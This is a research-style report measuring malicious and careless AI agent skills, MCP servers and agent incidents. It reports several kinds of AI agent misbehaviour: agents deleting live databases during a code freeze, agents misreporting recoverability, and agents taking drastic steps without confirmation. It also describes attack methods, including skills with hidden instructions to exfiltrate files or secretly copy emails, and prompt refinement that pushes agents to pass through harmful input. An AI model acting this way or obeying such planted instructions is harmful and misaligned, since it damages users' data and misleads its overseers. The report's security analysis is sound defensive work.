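
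Other app stores also vary too much to treat as one group. About 0.7% of the app files from Amazon's store were unwanted, nearly as low as Google Play's share, but the figure for Huawei's store was 11.7%.

None of these ratios isolates the effect of the store, because people who install apps elsewhere differ from those who don't. Some want pirated apps or tools that Google does not allow. According to Paganini, many of the harmful apps in Google's 2018 figures for the United States were tools for removing a phone's restrictions or faking its location to cheat at Pokémon Go. Google warned the people who had installed these apps but did not remove the apps.

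Apps that users installed by hand from a downloaded file show the same problem. Kotzias and colleagues found that these made up 0.7% of all installs in their data but 10.5% of unwanted ones, so each was about 19 times as likely to be unwanted as an install from Google Play. They note that many of these users may have known what they were installing. Moving such users to an official store might not change what they look for, and if the store refused to supply it, they might just go elsewhere.

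People in China have little access to Google Play, so their use of other stores isn't evidence of how careful they are. The antivirus data included few Chinese devices. It also came only from people who had installed security software, and they may be more cautious than most.

Google's rollout of developer verification could allow a fairer test that compares the same countries before and after the change. Google would need to publish harmful-install rates for apps from every source, but it removed installs from outside Google Play from its public charts in 2020.

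## Scanning agent skills and tool servers for flaws and malice

Google can estimate how many Android phones carry a harmful app because its software scans the phones. Nobody has a comparable measure for machines that run AI agents. Researchers and security companies instead download the contents of a store and scan them. This counts the bad components but not the people who installed them or lost anything as a result. Estimates of the malicious share range from 0.16% of skills to more than 40%, mainly because they are based on different definitions of "malicious".

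### From 98,380 skills to 157 confirmed attacks

In *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) aimed to count only skills built to do harm, leaving out careless mistakes. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and SkillsMP, two sites that index skills stored on GitHub.

They began with static analysis, which examines files without running them. It searched each skill for 14 suspicious patterns, such as code that collects passwords or downloads and runs a program. Hostile instructions in plain English can be worded in almost any way, so a language model also read the instructions. This step flagged 4,287 skills, or 4.4%.

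The researchers then ran each flagged skill in a sandbox stocked with fake passwords and keys as bait, and recorded which files it opened and which addresses it contacted. Of the 4,287 skills, 762 did something suspicious, such as sending the bait to an outside server. Two researchers independently read the logs and code for these 762, and labelled a skill malicious only if both agreed. They labelled 157 malicious, or 0.16% of the collection. Most of the other 605 were legitimate tools that have good reasons to do suspicious things, such as password managers and programs for testing a network's defences.

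One of the 157 skills was a calculator described as doing sums, division and square roots, but its script connected to a fixed internet address and gave whoever was at that address a command line on the user's machine. Another copied a legitimate 484-line skill for making presentations and added three lines instructing the agent to run a "backup" script, which uploaded the user's files to a stranger's server. Liu and colleagues found 84.2% of the malicious techniques in the skills' written instructions and 8.5% in executable code.

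The count of 157 malicious skills is a minimum. To see what the sandbox had missed, the researchers re-examined 413 of the 4,130 flagged skills they had not confirmed, and judged 1.9% of the sample to be attacks that needed several sessions to unfold. If the sample was typical, about 80 more skills are malicious, which raises the malicious share to 0.24%.

A further 93.2% of the sample contained "dormant triggers", code that waits for a condition the 60-second test did not meet. Liu and colleagues don't say how many of these triggers hid an attack. If all of them did, the malicious share would be about 4%. That is unlikely, because legitimate programs also wait for conditions, but the true share could be several times 0.16%.

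One publisher accounted for 85 of the 157 skills, using the same template to imitate a different brand in each. Without that publisher, the share would be 0.07%. The stores removed 147 of the skills within 30 days of the researchers' report. The study gives no installation figures, so it doesn't show how many people were exposed.

### The malware campaigns on ClawHub

ClawHub, where publishers upload skills directly, had a much higher share of malicious skills in early 2026. Koi audited all 2,857 skills then in the store and found 341 malicious ones, or 12% (*clawhavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting*, 2026). It traced 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

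The skills in this campaign looked professional and offered functions such as summarizing YouTube videos or tracking cryptocurrency wallets. Their instructions listed another program to install first, under "Prerequisites". On Windows this was a password-protected file, which antivirus scanners could not inspect. On a Mac it was a command to paste into the terminal, which downloaded Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. Atomic Stealer collects saved passwords, browser data and the contents of more than 60 cryptocurrency wallet programs. Twenty-nine of the skills had names resembling "ClawHub", such as "clawhubb".

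The six skills outside the campaign used other methods. One was disguised as a weather tool and sent the agent's settings file, where users keep their keys, to an outside address. Two contained a backdoor about 180 lines into working code for searching a betting market. The backdoor opened when someone used the search, so a reviewer who checked only the installation step would have missed it.

By 16 February Koi had counted 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700, a smaller share of a much larger store. Trend Micro, another security company, also reported ClawHub skills that spread Atomic Stealer. These largely overlapped with Koi's 341, so adding the two counts would count many skills twice. Trend Micro also found the skills on SkillsMP and skills.sh, and their code remained in ClawHub's public GitHub repository after the store removed them.

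Koi does not say how many people ran the malware. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* reports nearly 100 installations of one fake ClawHub tool while it was still online. Researchers or automated scanners may have made some of those installations.

Other companies examined ClawHub in the same weeks and found very different shares of malicious skills. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), a study by the security company Snyk, confirmed 76 malicious skills (1.9%) among 3,984, most of them from ClawHub. The security company Bitdefender put the share at about 17% of the skills it analysed, according to Unit 42.

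The estimates differ partly because attackers upload in bulk, which can change the share of malicious skills several-fold within days. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues worked from a stored copy of the store and say their count is too low for this reason. They found that one party had generated more than 40 skills from a single pattern. Probably only a small number of separate attackers are behind all these counts.

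### Alerts from automated scanners

Several stores show users the results of automated scans. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt et al., 2026) compared these results for skills collected from three stores and GitHub. ClawHub's own scanner flagged 41.9% of the skills it checked. On skills.sh, three outside scanners flagged 3.8%, 7.7% and 13.8%. Of 62,219 skills there, 19.29% were flagged by at least one scanner.

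These rates are similar to that of an earlier scan, which found risky patterns in 26.1% of 31,132 skills from skills.rest and SkillsMP. The scan could not distinguish attacks from mistakes or from features that a skill needs, and Liu and colleagues cite it as an example of what static analysis cannot settle. They later confirmed 0.16% of the skills from the same two sites as malicious.

The scanners also flag different skills. Holzbauer and colleagues looked at 27,111 skills that five tools had all checked. At least one tool flagged 8,402 of them, but 72% of those had a flag from only one tool, and just 33 had a flag from all five. The tools must be checking for different things, or most of their flags must be wrong.

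Counting by project can inflate these figures further. A GitHub project often contains many skills, and it counts as malicious if a scanner flags any of them. Under this rule, 45.9% of the projects behind skills.sh counted as malicious, as did 61.4% of the projects with widely installed skills.

Holzbauer and colleagues suspected that scanners misjudge skills because they read them in isolation. For example, a skill that tries out stolen passwords looks hostile by itself but normal inside a security testing project. They sampled skills that two tools had both flagged, downloaded the surrounding GitHub projects, and had a language model compare each skill with its project's documentation and code. Only 15 of 2,887 cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious. Two researchers also inspected 18 of the flagged projects by hand and judged all of them benign.

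The 0.52% is a share of skills that two tools had already flagged, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.16% that Liu and colleagues found among all skills. The sample also left out ClawHub, the store with the largest known malicious campaigns, because its skills have no GitHub project attached. An attacker can also defeat the check by putting a malicious skill in a project that matches it.

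Confirmed careless mistakes were also rare. Holzbauer and colleagues searched all 238,180 skills in their collection for passwords and keys that authors had left in by accident, and found 12 that worked. They also found 121 skills that skills.sh and another store, SkillsDirectory, still listed at seven abandoned GitHub addresses. Anyone could have registered the account names in those addresses and replaced the skills, much as on npm before it fixed trusted publishing, so the researchers registered the names themselves. The affected skills on skills.sh had a median of 25 downloads and a maximum of 2,032.

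A key inside a skill can also be evidence of malice. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found keys or passwords in 32% of the skills they confirmed as malicious. Honest developers leave their own keys in by mistake, whereas attackers include them on purpose, for example to log in to the server that receives the stolen data. A scanner that only detects keys would report both cases the same way.

### Comparing what a skill declares with what it does

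Most scanners don't try to tell whether a problem comes from carelessness or malice. Wu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, tried to do this for 49,943 skills from ClawHub. All three work for Palo Alto Networks, whose research group Unit 42 published a summary alongside an advertisement for the company's protection products. The company benefits if customers think skills are dangerous, but the main finding was that most of the problems were not hostile.

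Their method works as follows:

1. It starts from a fixed list of 29 capabilities, such as reading files, sending data over the network and using credentials.
2. To establish what the skill declares, a program reads the fields in its header, and a language model reads its description. The model has to quote the passage that supports each capability it reports.
3. To establish what the skill does, other programs search its code for the same capabilities and trace where data goes, for example from a file to a network connection. A language model reads the instructions for anything they tell the agent to do.
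4. The method compares the two lists. Each difference is a deviation, which may be something the skill does without declaring it or something it declares and never does.
5. It looks for combinations that could form an attack, such as reading a password, encoding it and sending it out.
6. It labels the probable intent behind each deviation. Fifteen fixed rules decide 45.9% of the cases, and a language model decides the rest after considering all of the skill's deviations together.

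The spreadsheet summariser that uploads files for "validation" would fail this check. The method would record an undeclared network capability and probably a chain from the file to the network, and would then have to determine whether the author was hostile.

Wu and colleagues found 250,706 deviations, and at least 80.0% of the skills had one. They labelled 163,754 of the deviations by intent, classing 81.1% as oversight and 18.9% as adversarial. They also predicted that 2,490 skills, or 5.0%, contained a multi-stage attack chain.

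The 81.1% is a share of mismatches, not of skills, incidents or losses. Documentation errors were the largest category, at 38.2% of the labelled deviations. If a skill's description doesn't mention that it reads a settings file, the author was careless, but the omission gives an attacker nothing to exploit and may never affect anyone. The figures therefore don't show that carelessness does four times as much harm as malice, or that it does any harm.

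The split is also less certain than it looks. Wu and colleagues left 86,952 deviations unlabeled, and their 81.1% includes 8,004 that they called ambiguous. The adversarial share of all deviations would be 12% if every unlabeled or ambiguous case were innocent, and 50% if every one were hostile. The true share is probably closer to 12%, but these doubtful cases outnumber the adversarial ones by about three to one.

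Nobody checked the intent labels against human judgement. Wu and colleagues had people review 150 deviations, but only to see whether the method had identified the capabilities correctly. The method also records that data leaves the machine but not where it goes, so a request to the extension author's own service looks the same as a request to a thief's server. Knowing the destination would settle the case of the spreadsheet summariser.

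The method classed 96% of undeclared instructions that try to control the agent as adversarial, compared with 56% for undeclared credential use, 37% for network access and 10% for file access. Some of this variation comes from the method's fixed rules, which take the type of capability into account when assigning a label. But the pattern is also plausible, since an honest author has many reasons to read a file and few to forbid the agent to consult the user.

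### Why one study predicts 5.0% and another confirms 0.16%

The share of ClawHub skills with predicted attack chains is about 30 times the share of skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed as malicious elsewhere. Both figures can be right, because predicted attack chains differ from confirmed malice and the skills came from different stores.

Wu and colleagues did not run the skills. They counted a skill towards the 5.0% if its files contained steps that could add up to an attack, whether or not anything would trigger them, so the figure includes harmless skills that look dangerous. Liu and colleagues counted a skill only if it misbehaved within a short test and two people agreed that the behaviour was deliberate, so their method misses attacks that start later.

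The stores also differed. ClawHub was the main target of the early campaigns, and in February Koi confirmed that more than 5.0% of the skills there were malicious.

False alarms probably also explain part of the gap. Wu and colleagues built a malware detector from the same evidence and tested it on 44 of the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues had found, mixed with 410 harmless ones. It caught 28 of the 44 and wrongly flagged 10 of the 410. If 0.16% of a store's skills were malicious, a detector with these error rates would flag about 2.5% of the store, and only about one flag in 25 would be correct. Predicting attack chains is a separate step with unknown error rates, but it faces the same difficulty. Wu and colleagues call the skills they flagged candidates for review.

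| Study | Store | Skills checked | Share | Basis for the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | skills.rest and SkillsMP | 98,380 | 0.16% | Hostile behaviour in a sandbox, confirmed by two people |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Mostly ClawHub | 3,984 | 1.9% | Scanner flags, confirmed by hand |
| Wu and colleagues | ClawHub | 49,943 | 5.0% | Attack chains predicted from the files |
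| Koi | ClawHub | 2,857 | 12% | Audit findings, confirmed by a researcher |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | ClawHub | 14,244 | 41.9% | Flags from the store's own scanner |

Anyone who quotes one of these figures as the share of malicious skills should say which store it covers and whether a person confirmed the cases. None of the figures is weighted by installations.

### 1.7 million installs and an unknown number of victims

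The largest installation count for a malicious skill family comes from skills.sh, a store run by the web company Vercel. According to Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, an attacker copied the entire GitHub project of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, on 2 July 2026 and published it under a similar name. The copied skills were harmless when skills.sh first recorded installations on 5 July.

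On 11 July the attacker added a setup guide to the project that told agents to download and run a program. The program searched the machine for passwords and keys in more than 100 places. The main skill files still described ordinary tasks and sent the agent to the guide only when Paperclip needed installing. Because agents load a skill in stages, someone who read only the main file would not have seen the hostile command.

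The attacker planted these skills. Nobody had broken into the real Paperclip project, and its developers did nothing wrong. The check that Holzbauer and colleagues proposed would probably have found little wrong, because the attacker had copied a whole genuine project for the skills to match.

By 2 August the skills in this family had more than 1.7 million installs combined. Zenity cautions that this is not a count of separate users and that it does not know the number of victims. The store showed close to 300,000 installs for each skill, so if most people installed the whole family at once, the total counts each of them several times. Automated installations would add to the count, as on npm. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that publishers can inflate download counts, which seems plausible here. When Holzbauer and colleagues examined skills.sh a few months earlier, only 755 of 62,219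 skills had passed 1,000 installs.

Installing one of these skills also caused no loss by itself. The agent had to open the setup guide and follow it, or the user had to run the attacker's copy of Paperclip. When Zenity ran the skills in a test environment, it saw the program collect credentials, so the attack worked, but the share of installs that led to theft is unknown. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Zenity could not say how many people had fallen victim, so its headline is unsupported.

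The same attacker also published two packages on PyPI that month, with similar code for stealing credentials. Outside researchers spotted the first in under two hours and the second within one hour. The hostile skills stayed on skills.sh for three weeks and appeared in its list of trending skills. Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed them within 12 hours of Zenity's report, so almost all of the delay was in detecting them. Many people watch PyPI for malware, and this comparison suggests far fewer were watching skills.sh.

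### Flaws in the code of MCP servers

Studies of MCP servers have mostly looked for careless mistakes. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) searched the source code of 39,884 servers on GitHub for places where text from outside reaches a dangerous function without a proper check. The calculator that runs any text as code has this kind of flaw.

VIPER-MCP first traces the path from a tool's inputs to functions that run commands, fetch web addresses or open files. A language model then writes a request that might lead an agent to call the flawed tool with harmful input. The system runs the request, checks how far the input got, and revises the request until the attack has a visible effect or the attempts run out.

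Sun and colleagues confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws in this way, or about one for every 376 servers. Of these, 67 have an identifier in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. One was in Bytebot, an open-source agent with about 11,000 stars on GitHub. Its file-writing tool put the file name the agent supplied straight into a system command. An attacker who got the agent to use a specially written file name could take full control of the container, the isolated environment in which Bytebot runs.

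The agent itself sometimes blocked an attack. In a server called context-sync, a flaw let an attacker break out of a quoted file path and add a command, but the agent kept rewriting the strange path into a harmless one before passing it on. The attack worked only after several rounds, when the request included a firm instruction to leave the text unchanged. A flaw in a server's code is less dangerous if it can be reached only through an agent, but an attacker who can keep trying may still succeed.

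The 106 is an undercount because the search covered only three kinds of flaw and left out tools whose stated purpose is to run commands. Sun and colleagues also tested VIPER-MCP on 130 servers with known flaws, and it missed ten. But VIPER-MCP had itself discovered the flaws in 67 of those servers. If all ten misses were among the other 63, it missed 16% of the flaws that other people had found.

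Two older scanners did much worse on the same test. They missed 64% and 73% of the flawed servers, and wrongly flagged 43% and 25% of 130 servers that experts had found sound. One judges servers largely by their tool descriptions, so it flags powerful tools and misses mistakes in the code. Flaw rates from scanners of this kind alone are weak evidence of how careless server authors are.

### Flaws in servers on the public internet

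In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026), an independent researcher, found 640 working MCP servers on the public internet in July 2026, sent test requests to 414 of them, and identified 68 flaws serious enough to report. That is about 16 flaws per 100 servers tested, roughly 60 times the rate that VIPER-MCP found in source code.

The two rates differ for several reasons. Padilla tested for more kinds of flaw and sent requests straight to the servers, with no agent in between to alter them. Some servers in the GitHub collection may never have gone into use. Padilla's standard of proof was also lower in some cases. The evidence that one server could reach a protected address holding cloud credentials was a response time of 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for an ordinary unreachable address. That delay suggests a flaw but doesn't show that an attacker could have obtained the credentials.

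Padilla reports that 91.8% of the tested servers did not use OAuth, a standard way for users to grant a program limited access to an account, though some of these used other kinds of key or token. The one scan that counted servers whose tools anyone could call without a credential found 106 among 464, or 23%. Open access may be harmless for a server that only provides public information.

Tools that run commands are a clearer problem. Across the 640 servers, 687 tools offered to run system commands without requiring a login. Whoever set up such a server has in effect given strangers a command line. A search for flaws like VIPER-MCP's would exclude these tools by design, because their code contains no hidden mistake.

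Of the 464 servers that Padilla found on 21 July, 193 were gone three days later. A flawed server that disappears is exposed for less time, but its owner may not have fixed the flaw, since the same server can return at another address.

Sun and colleagues and Padilla both measured what an attacker could do. Neither study reports a victim of the flaws it found.

### Postmark and Asana

Few malicious MCP servers are known outside researchers' experiments. The best-known is postmark-mcp, an npm package that posed as a server for Postmark, a service companies use to send email. Its early versions worked normally. Version 1.0.16, which its author released on 17 September 2025, added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the author controlled. Researchers reported this publicly about a week later.

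They estimated that about 300 organisations used the package. They had no list of users, so they assumed that a fifth of its roughly 1,500 weekly downloads came from organisations that used it. The figure estimates how many organisations were exposed, and the number of emails the author received is unknown. postmark-mcp was a planted component because its publisher wrote the hostile line, although a review of the first versions would have found nothing wrong. Liu and colleagues found a skill that did the same thing in plain English, by telling the agent to add a hidden recipient to emails and not to mention it to the user.

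Users are unlikely to notice malicious tool servers on their own. In a 2025 study of attacks through MCP, Song, Shen and colleagues got their own malicious servers accepted by three public directories. The 20 participants in their user study struggled to tell malicious servers from legitimate ones.

A careless mistake at Asana, which makes project management software, affected more organisations than postmark-mcp is estimated to have. Asana launched an MCP server in May 2025 so that agents could work with its customers' data. On 4 June it discovered a bug that could show one organisation's data to users in another. Asana took the server offline for nearly two weeks and said the bug affected about 1,000 customers.

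Nobody had attacked Asana. Whether the bug caused harm or only exposure depends on whether any user saw another company's data. The bug was in a server that ran on Asana's own machines, so customers could not have found it by scanning anything they had installed.

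## Counting the harm that agents have done so far

Scans of skills and tool servers find components that could do damage, but they rarely identify anyone who suffered it. Incident catalogues start from reported events. In autumn 2026 two research groups published catalogues of agent incidents that separate actual harm from researchers' demonstrations. In one catalogue, most of the actual harm involved no attacker, while in the other, attacks caused slightly more than half of it.

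### What the two catalogues counted

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam et al., 2026) presents ROGUE-AI, a system that collects reports of agent incidents and rebuilds them as experiments. Its searches found 253 incidents that first became public between January 2025 and October 2026. The system then checked its record of each incident against the most detailed source available, such as the company's own account. It corrected 76 records and found that two contradicted their sources. In one, a headline had blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

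The catalogue keeps an incident only if an action the agent chose caused the harm, and 199 incidents met its conditions. Of these, 72 harmed real people or organisations, and 62 of the 72 had no attacker. Researchers demonstrated another 89 on products, and all but one of those involved an attacker. The remaining 38 came from AI companies' own tests or from reports about attack campaigns. Attackers had a role in 55% of all 199 incidents, but in only 14% of those that harmed real people or organisations.

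Demonstrations are a poor guide to real harm partly because researchers mostly study prompt injection. It accounts for 76 of the 89 demonstrations but only two of the 72 real harms. The most common real harm was data loss, with 32 cases. In 23 cases the agent acted on the wrong target, such as the wrong database, folder or amount of money. In another 21 it took a drastic step that a person would normally have had to confirm.

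Language models assigned these labels, so some may be wrong. When one model labelled the 72 real harms again without seeing the earlier labels, its labels for whether an attacker was present matched the earlier ones in 66 cases. Even if the catalogue had missed an attacker in all six of the other cases, 56 of the 72 would still have no attacker.

The second catalogue, *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), is larger and goes back further. It contains 487 records that became public between 2022 and 5 September 2026, many of them flaws that researchers reported to vendors. The registry counts harm as realised only if a real party suffered a consequence. A proof of concept against a live system still counts as a demonstration, according to the website that hosts the records (Enkrypt AI, *Agent Incident Registry*).

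Kumar and colleagues' main population is the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action, and 81 of these involved realised harm. The cells of their appendix table add up to 44 harms from attacks and 34 from failures without an adversary. The other three came from research or vulnerability reports. In one, attacker-controlled code ran on the machines of 16 users who had not agreed to take part.

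| | ROGUE-AI | Agent Incident Registry, main population |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents or records | 199 | 336 |
| Realised harm | 72 | 81 |
| Realised harm from attacks | 10 | 44 |
| Realised harm without an attacker | 62 | 34 |
| Realised harm from research or vulnerability reports | Not a separate group | 3 |

### Rebuilding the Replit deletion

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent made by the software company Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. This happened during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change the live system. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion and said the company was starting to separate development and live databases automatically.

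Nobody attacked the agent, so this was harm without an attacker. But reports like this usually establish what happened and leave the cause open. The agent may have been careless, it may have had too much access, or it may have misunderstood its task. ROGUE-AI tests the cause that a report blames, in this case a database that the agent's development work shared with the live site:

1. A language model breaks the report into a task, an environment, a hazard, an action and a harm, and ties each part to a sentence in the report.
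2. Another model builds an offline copy of the situation. In the Replit copy, the agent's instructions declare a code freeze, and the user reports a broken search for executives. The project's notes explain that the test and live versions share one database. Running the tests recreates the table of executives, which wipes 1,206 live records.
3. The builder also makes a matched control, which differs only in the hazard. Here the tests use a temporary database, so running them destroys nothing of value.
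4. A model from a different company reviews the copies. A script that acts recklessly must cause the harm in the first copy and must never cause it in the control.
5. The models under test work on the task in both copies. Ordinary code then inspects the database to see whether the records survived, because agents often misreport what they have done.

The effect of the hazard is the difference between two probabilities:

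effect = Pr(harm | hazard present) − Pr(harm | hazard removed)

Without the control, harm that the task would have caused anyway could look like the work of the hazard.

In the Replit test, the models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. Results varied widely by model. GPT-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, never wiped the records in 60 repeated sessions. When the researchers ran two other models inside the commercial products Codex and Claude Code, both asked for permission because of the freeze.

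The replication may not match what Replit's agent did. Fortune reported that the agent said it had panicked over empty query results and run unauthorised commands, whereas the agent in the replication runs a test suite. Agents' explanations of their mistakes are unreliable, so its account may also be wrong. Still, the experiment shows that a shared database is dangerous even when an agent is only trying to check its work.

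### How often the harm recurred

Wang and colleagues built 108 replications of 96 incidents and ran five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on them, usually three times in each condition. The models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of control sessions.

| Cause of the incident | Sessions with harm, lowest to highest of the five models |
|---|---|
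| All replications | 18% to 33% |
| No attacker | 20% to 31% |
| Attacker | 13% to 37% |
| Malicious or changed component | 49% to 73% |
| Instruction from an untrusted source | 0% to 28% |
| Drastic step without confirmation | 29% to 44% |
| Wrong target | 17% to 21% |

For every model, replications without an attacker caused more harm than replications of prompt injection. Across all attacks, however, three of the five models did slightly or moderately worse with an attacker than without one, largely because of malicious components.

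Those components, which include skills and MCP servers, caused harm so often because the user had asked the agent to install or use them, and the agent then followed their authors' setup steps. GPT-5.6-luna ran a malicious skill's installer in 28 of 30 repeated sessions. In 30 of 30, it also sent mail through a server that added a hidden recipient, as postmark-mcp did. The mail result reflects the server more than the model, since any email the agent sent through it counted as harm.

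The 49% to 73% is the share of sessions that ended in harm once an agent had a task involving the component. It is the nearest available figure to a conversion rate for hostile extensions, but it can't be used to estimate victims from download counts, such as the 1.7 million installs of the fake Paperclip skills. ROGUE-AI has no comparable figure for careless extensions, because its component category covers only those that were malicious or changed after approval.

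The rates also don't measure how common each hazard is. A malicious component was roughly three times as likely as a wrong-target hazard to cause harm in a session. But if agents encountered wrong-target hazards 100 times as often, those hazards would cause about 30 times as many harmful sessions.

An agent's surroundings affected harm rates far more than the choice of model did. Differences between the replications explained 75% of the variation, and differences between the five models explained 2%. The agents seldom recognised the danger. In 64 of the 164 harmful sessions that the researchers examined, the agent had read something that revealed the hazard but did not name it before acting.

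Newer models may do better. Claude Sonnet 5.5, tested separately on 63 of the replications, caused harm in 12% of sessions with the hazard, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models on the same replications. None of those five repeated the harm in 51 of the 108 replications. Wang and colleagues report an overall success rate of 89% at reproducing the harm, but that includes later attempts with older or weaker models and with corrected replications.

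### Why the catalogues disagree

Attacks account for 14% of realised harms in ROGUE-AI and 54% in the registry's main population. These figures appear to conflict partly because "in the wild" is used in two ways. Wang and colleagues use it for any real-world harm, with or without an attacker, whereas Kumar and colleagues use it for attacks and attempted attacks.

The catalogues also differ in which incidents they include. ROGUE-AI excludes those in which an agent did what a malicious owner wanted, while the registry's categories allow them. ROGUE-AI lists ten attack campaigns from threat reports separately from its 72 real harms. Adding all ten would raise the number of attacks to 20, still far below the 62 harms without an attacker.

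The two catalogues also differ in the periods they cover and the sources they use. ROGUE-AI covers September and October 2026, which the registry mostly misses. ROGUE-AI lists 13 incidents without an attacker for 2025 and 77 for January to October 2026, compared with 50 and 59 incidents with an attacker. Kumar and colleagues drew on security advisories, threat intelligence and reports of supply-chain attacks, all of which are more likely to describe attackers than accidents. Their employer sells agent-security products, which they disclose as a conflict of interest. Nobody has matched the two catalogues record by record, so how much each difference contributes is unknown.

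The choice of population can reverse the ranking even within the registry. Its tables give these totals for realised harm:

| Records included | From attacks | Without an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| A generative AI system took the action (336 records) | 44 | 34 |
| Any AI system took the action (380 records) | 44 | 77 |
| All records (487) | 92 | 87 |

The second row adds 43 harms from physical machines that act on their own, such as self-driving vehicles. These harms matter for safety but not to someone choosing skills for an office agent. The third row adds cases in which the AI system was the target of an attack or a person acted on its output.

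Each record also counts equally, however many people the event affected. The registry counts a campaign as one record, so the 335 malicious skills of the ClawHavoc campaign would count the same as one user's deleted folder. This probably understates malice, since attackers try to reach as many victims as they can. It can also understate carelessness, since Asana's bug affected about 1,000 customers but was one event.

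Both catalogues depend on what people make public, and Kumar and colleagues warn that their counts cannot be used to estimate how often agents fail. Adding the catalogues together would not help, because they overlap. Both include the Replit deletion.

Even careful searches miss many incidents. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a third collection, of 695 incidents from two public databases. It covers chatbots as well as other agents, and includes only failures that arose between an agent and the people using or encountering it. The researchers then sampled the database entries that their search had passed over and found that 8.2% qualified. That suggests the search missed about 230 incidents, roughly a quarter of those that belonged in the collection.

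### Harm that the catalogues leave out

The requirement that the agent's own action caused the harm makes sense for studying agents, but it excludes much of the damage that matters for studying extensions. A hijacked package can steal passwords as soon as a program loads it, before any language model has made a choice. The ClawHub skills that told users to paste a command into their terminal got them to install the malware themselves, so the agent did nothing harmful there either.

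Restricting the registry to records in which an AI system acted cuts the records of realised harm from 92 to 44 for attacks, but only from 87 to 77 for harm without an attacker. Both catalogues' headline figures therefore understate malice compared with a count of all harm that involves agents.

ROGUE-AI also leaves out some harm caused by carelessness, because it excludes failures of a vendor's own infrastructure. That would rule out Asana's bug, one of the clearest examples of damage or exposure from an honest author's tool server.

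### The DataTalks.Club deletion

A widely reported case from 2026 is typical of the harm agents do without an attacker. Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data and machine learning. On 26 February he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up a new website on Amazon's cloud. The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources according to a written plan. Terraform keeps a list of the resources it manages in a state file.

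In the interview Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev describes a series of mistakes:

1. The agent advised him to keep the new site separate from the existing course platform. He combined them to save money.
2. He had left the state file on his old computer. Terraform therefore found no record of the existing resources and began creating duplicates. He had turned off the agent's permission prompts, so this started before he had finished reading the plan.
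3. He stopped it and told the agent to delete only the new resources. Meanwhile, he copied over an archive that contained the old state file.
4. The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder, which replaced the list of duplicates with the list for the live platform. Grigorev did not notice.
5. The agent suggested deleting everything on the list with one command, "terraform destroy", and he let it go ahead.

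The command took down the site's network, servers and database and deleted the automatic backups, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1424*. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and scores. Grigorev writes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* that Amazon had kept a hidden copy and helped restore the data in about 24 hours, and that he had to buy a more expensive support plan.

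Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, but that mistake would have done little damage without the later ones. Grigorev blames the process that let the agent reach the live system, not the agent itself, and has since set up nightly backups independent of the database. Amazon also contributed to the loss by deleting the database's backups along with it, which surprised Grigorev even though he teaches Terraform.

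Terraform worked correctly. A malware scan or code review would have found nothing relevant, and no fix from its author was needed. ROGUE-AI classifies the incident as a wrong target.

### Agent mistakes and careless extensions

In most of the 62 harms without an attacker in ROGUE-AI, an agent used a sound tool on the wrong thing or without asking. In one case, an OpenClaw assistant was told only to suggest which emails to delete. During a long session, the host shortened the conversation to save space and lost the instruction, and the agent deleted more than 200 emails. No extension was at fault, although the host's makers could have designed it to keep the instruction.

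The "62 of 72" figure is therefore not the share of harm that careless extension authors caused. ROGUE-AI puts 28 of the 199 incidents in a separate group for MCP servers, skills and extensions. In 17 of these, the component was malicious or had changed after the user approved it. In nine, the agent followed an instruction from an untrusted source. The last two involved a drastic step without confirmation and a false statement that someone relied on.

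The extension group thus leans heavily towards malice, unlike the catalogue as a whole, but most of the group's incidents caused no real harm. Only ten of the 72 real harms involved an attacker, and two of those were prompt injections, so malicious components can account for at most eight. ROGUE-AI attributes little real harm to extensions from either cause, which leaves little basis for ranking carelessness against malice.

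Careless extensions are also hard to find in the catalogue because it has no label for them. If a non-malicious server has a flaw that lets hostile text through, the label records the hostile text, and if a tool's confusing output misleads an agent, the label records the agent's mistake.

In one case, an agent sent cryptocurrency tokens worth about $441,000 when it meant to send a small sum. Wang and colleagues attribute the mistake to a token amount in the wrong unit. This counts as a wrong target, but if the wallet tool showed the amount without its unit, the tool's author was careless too, and a clearer display might have prevented the loss. Someone would have to inspect the tools in each of the 62 cases to find out how many are like this.

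### Damage to users' files

A third source, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), covers only agents' misuse of files on people's computers. It is a study of 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe weaknesses without showing any damage.

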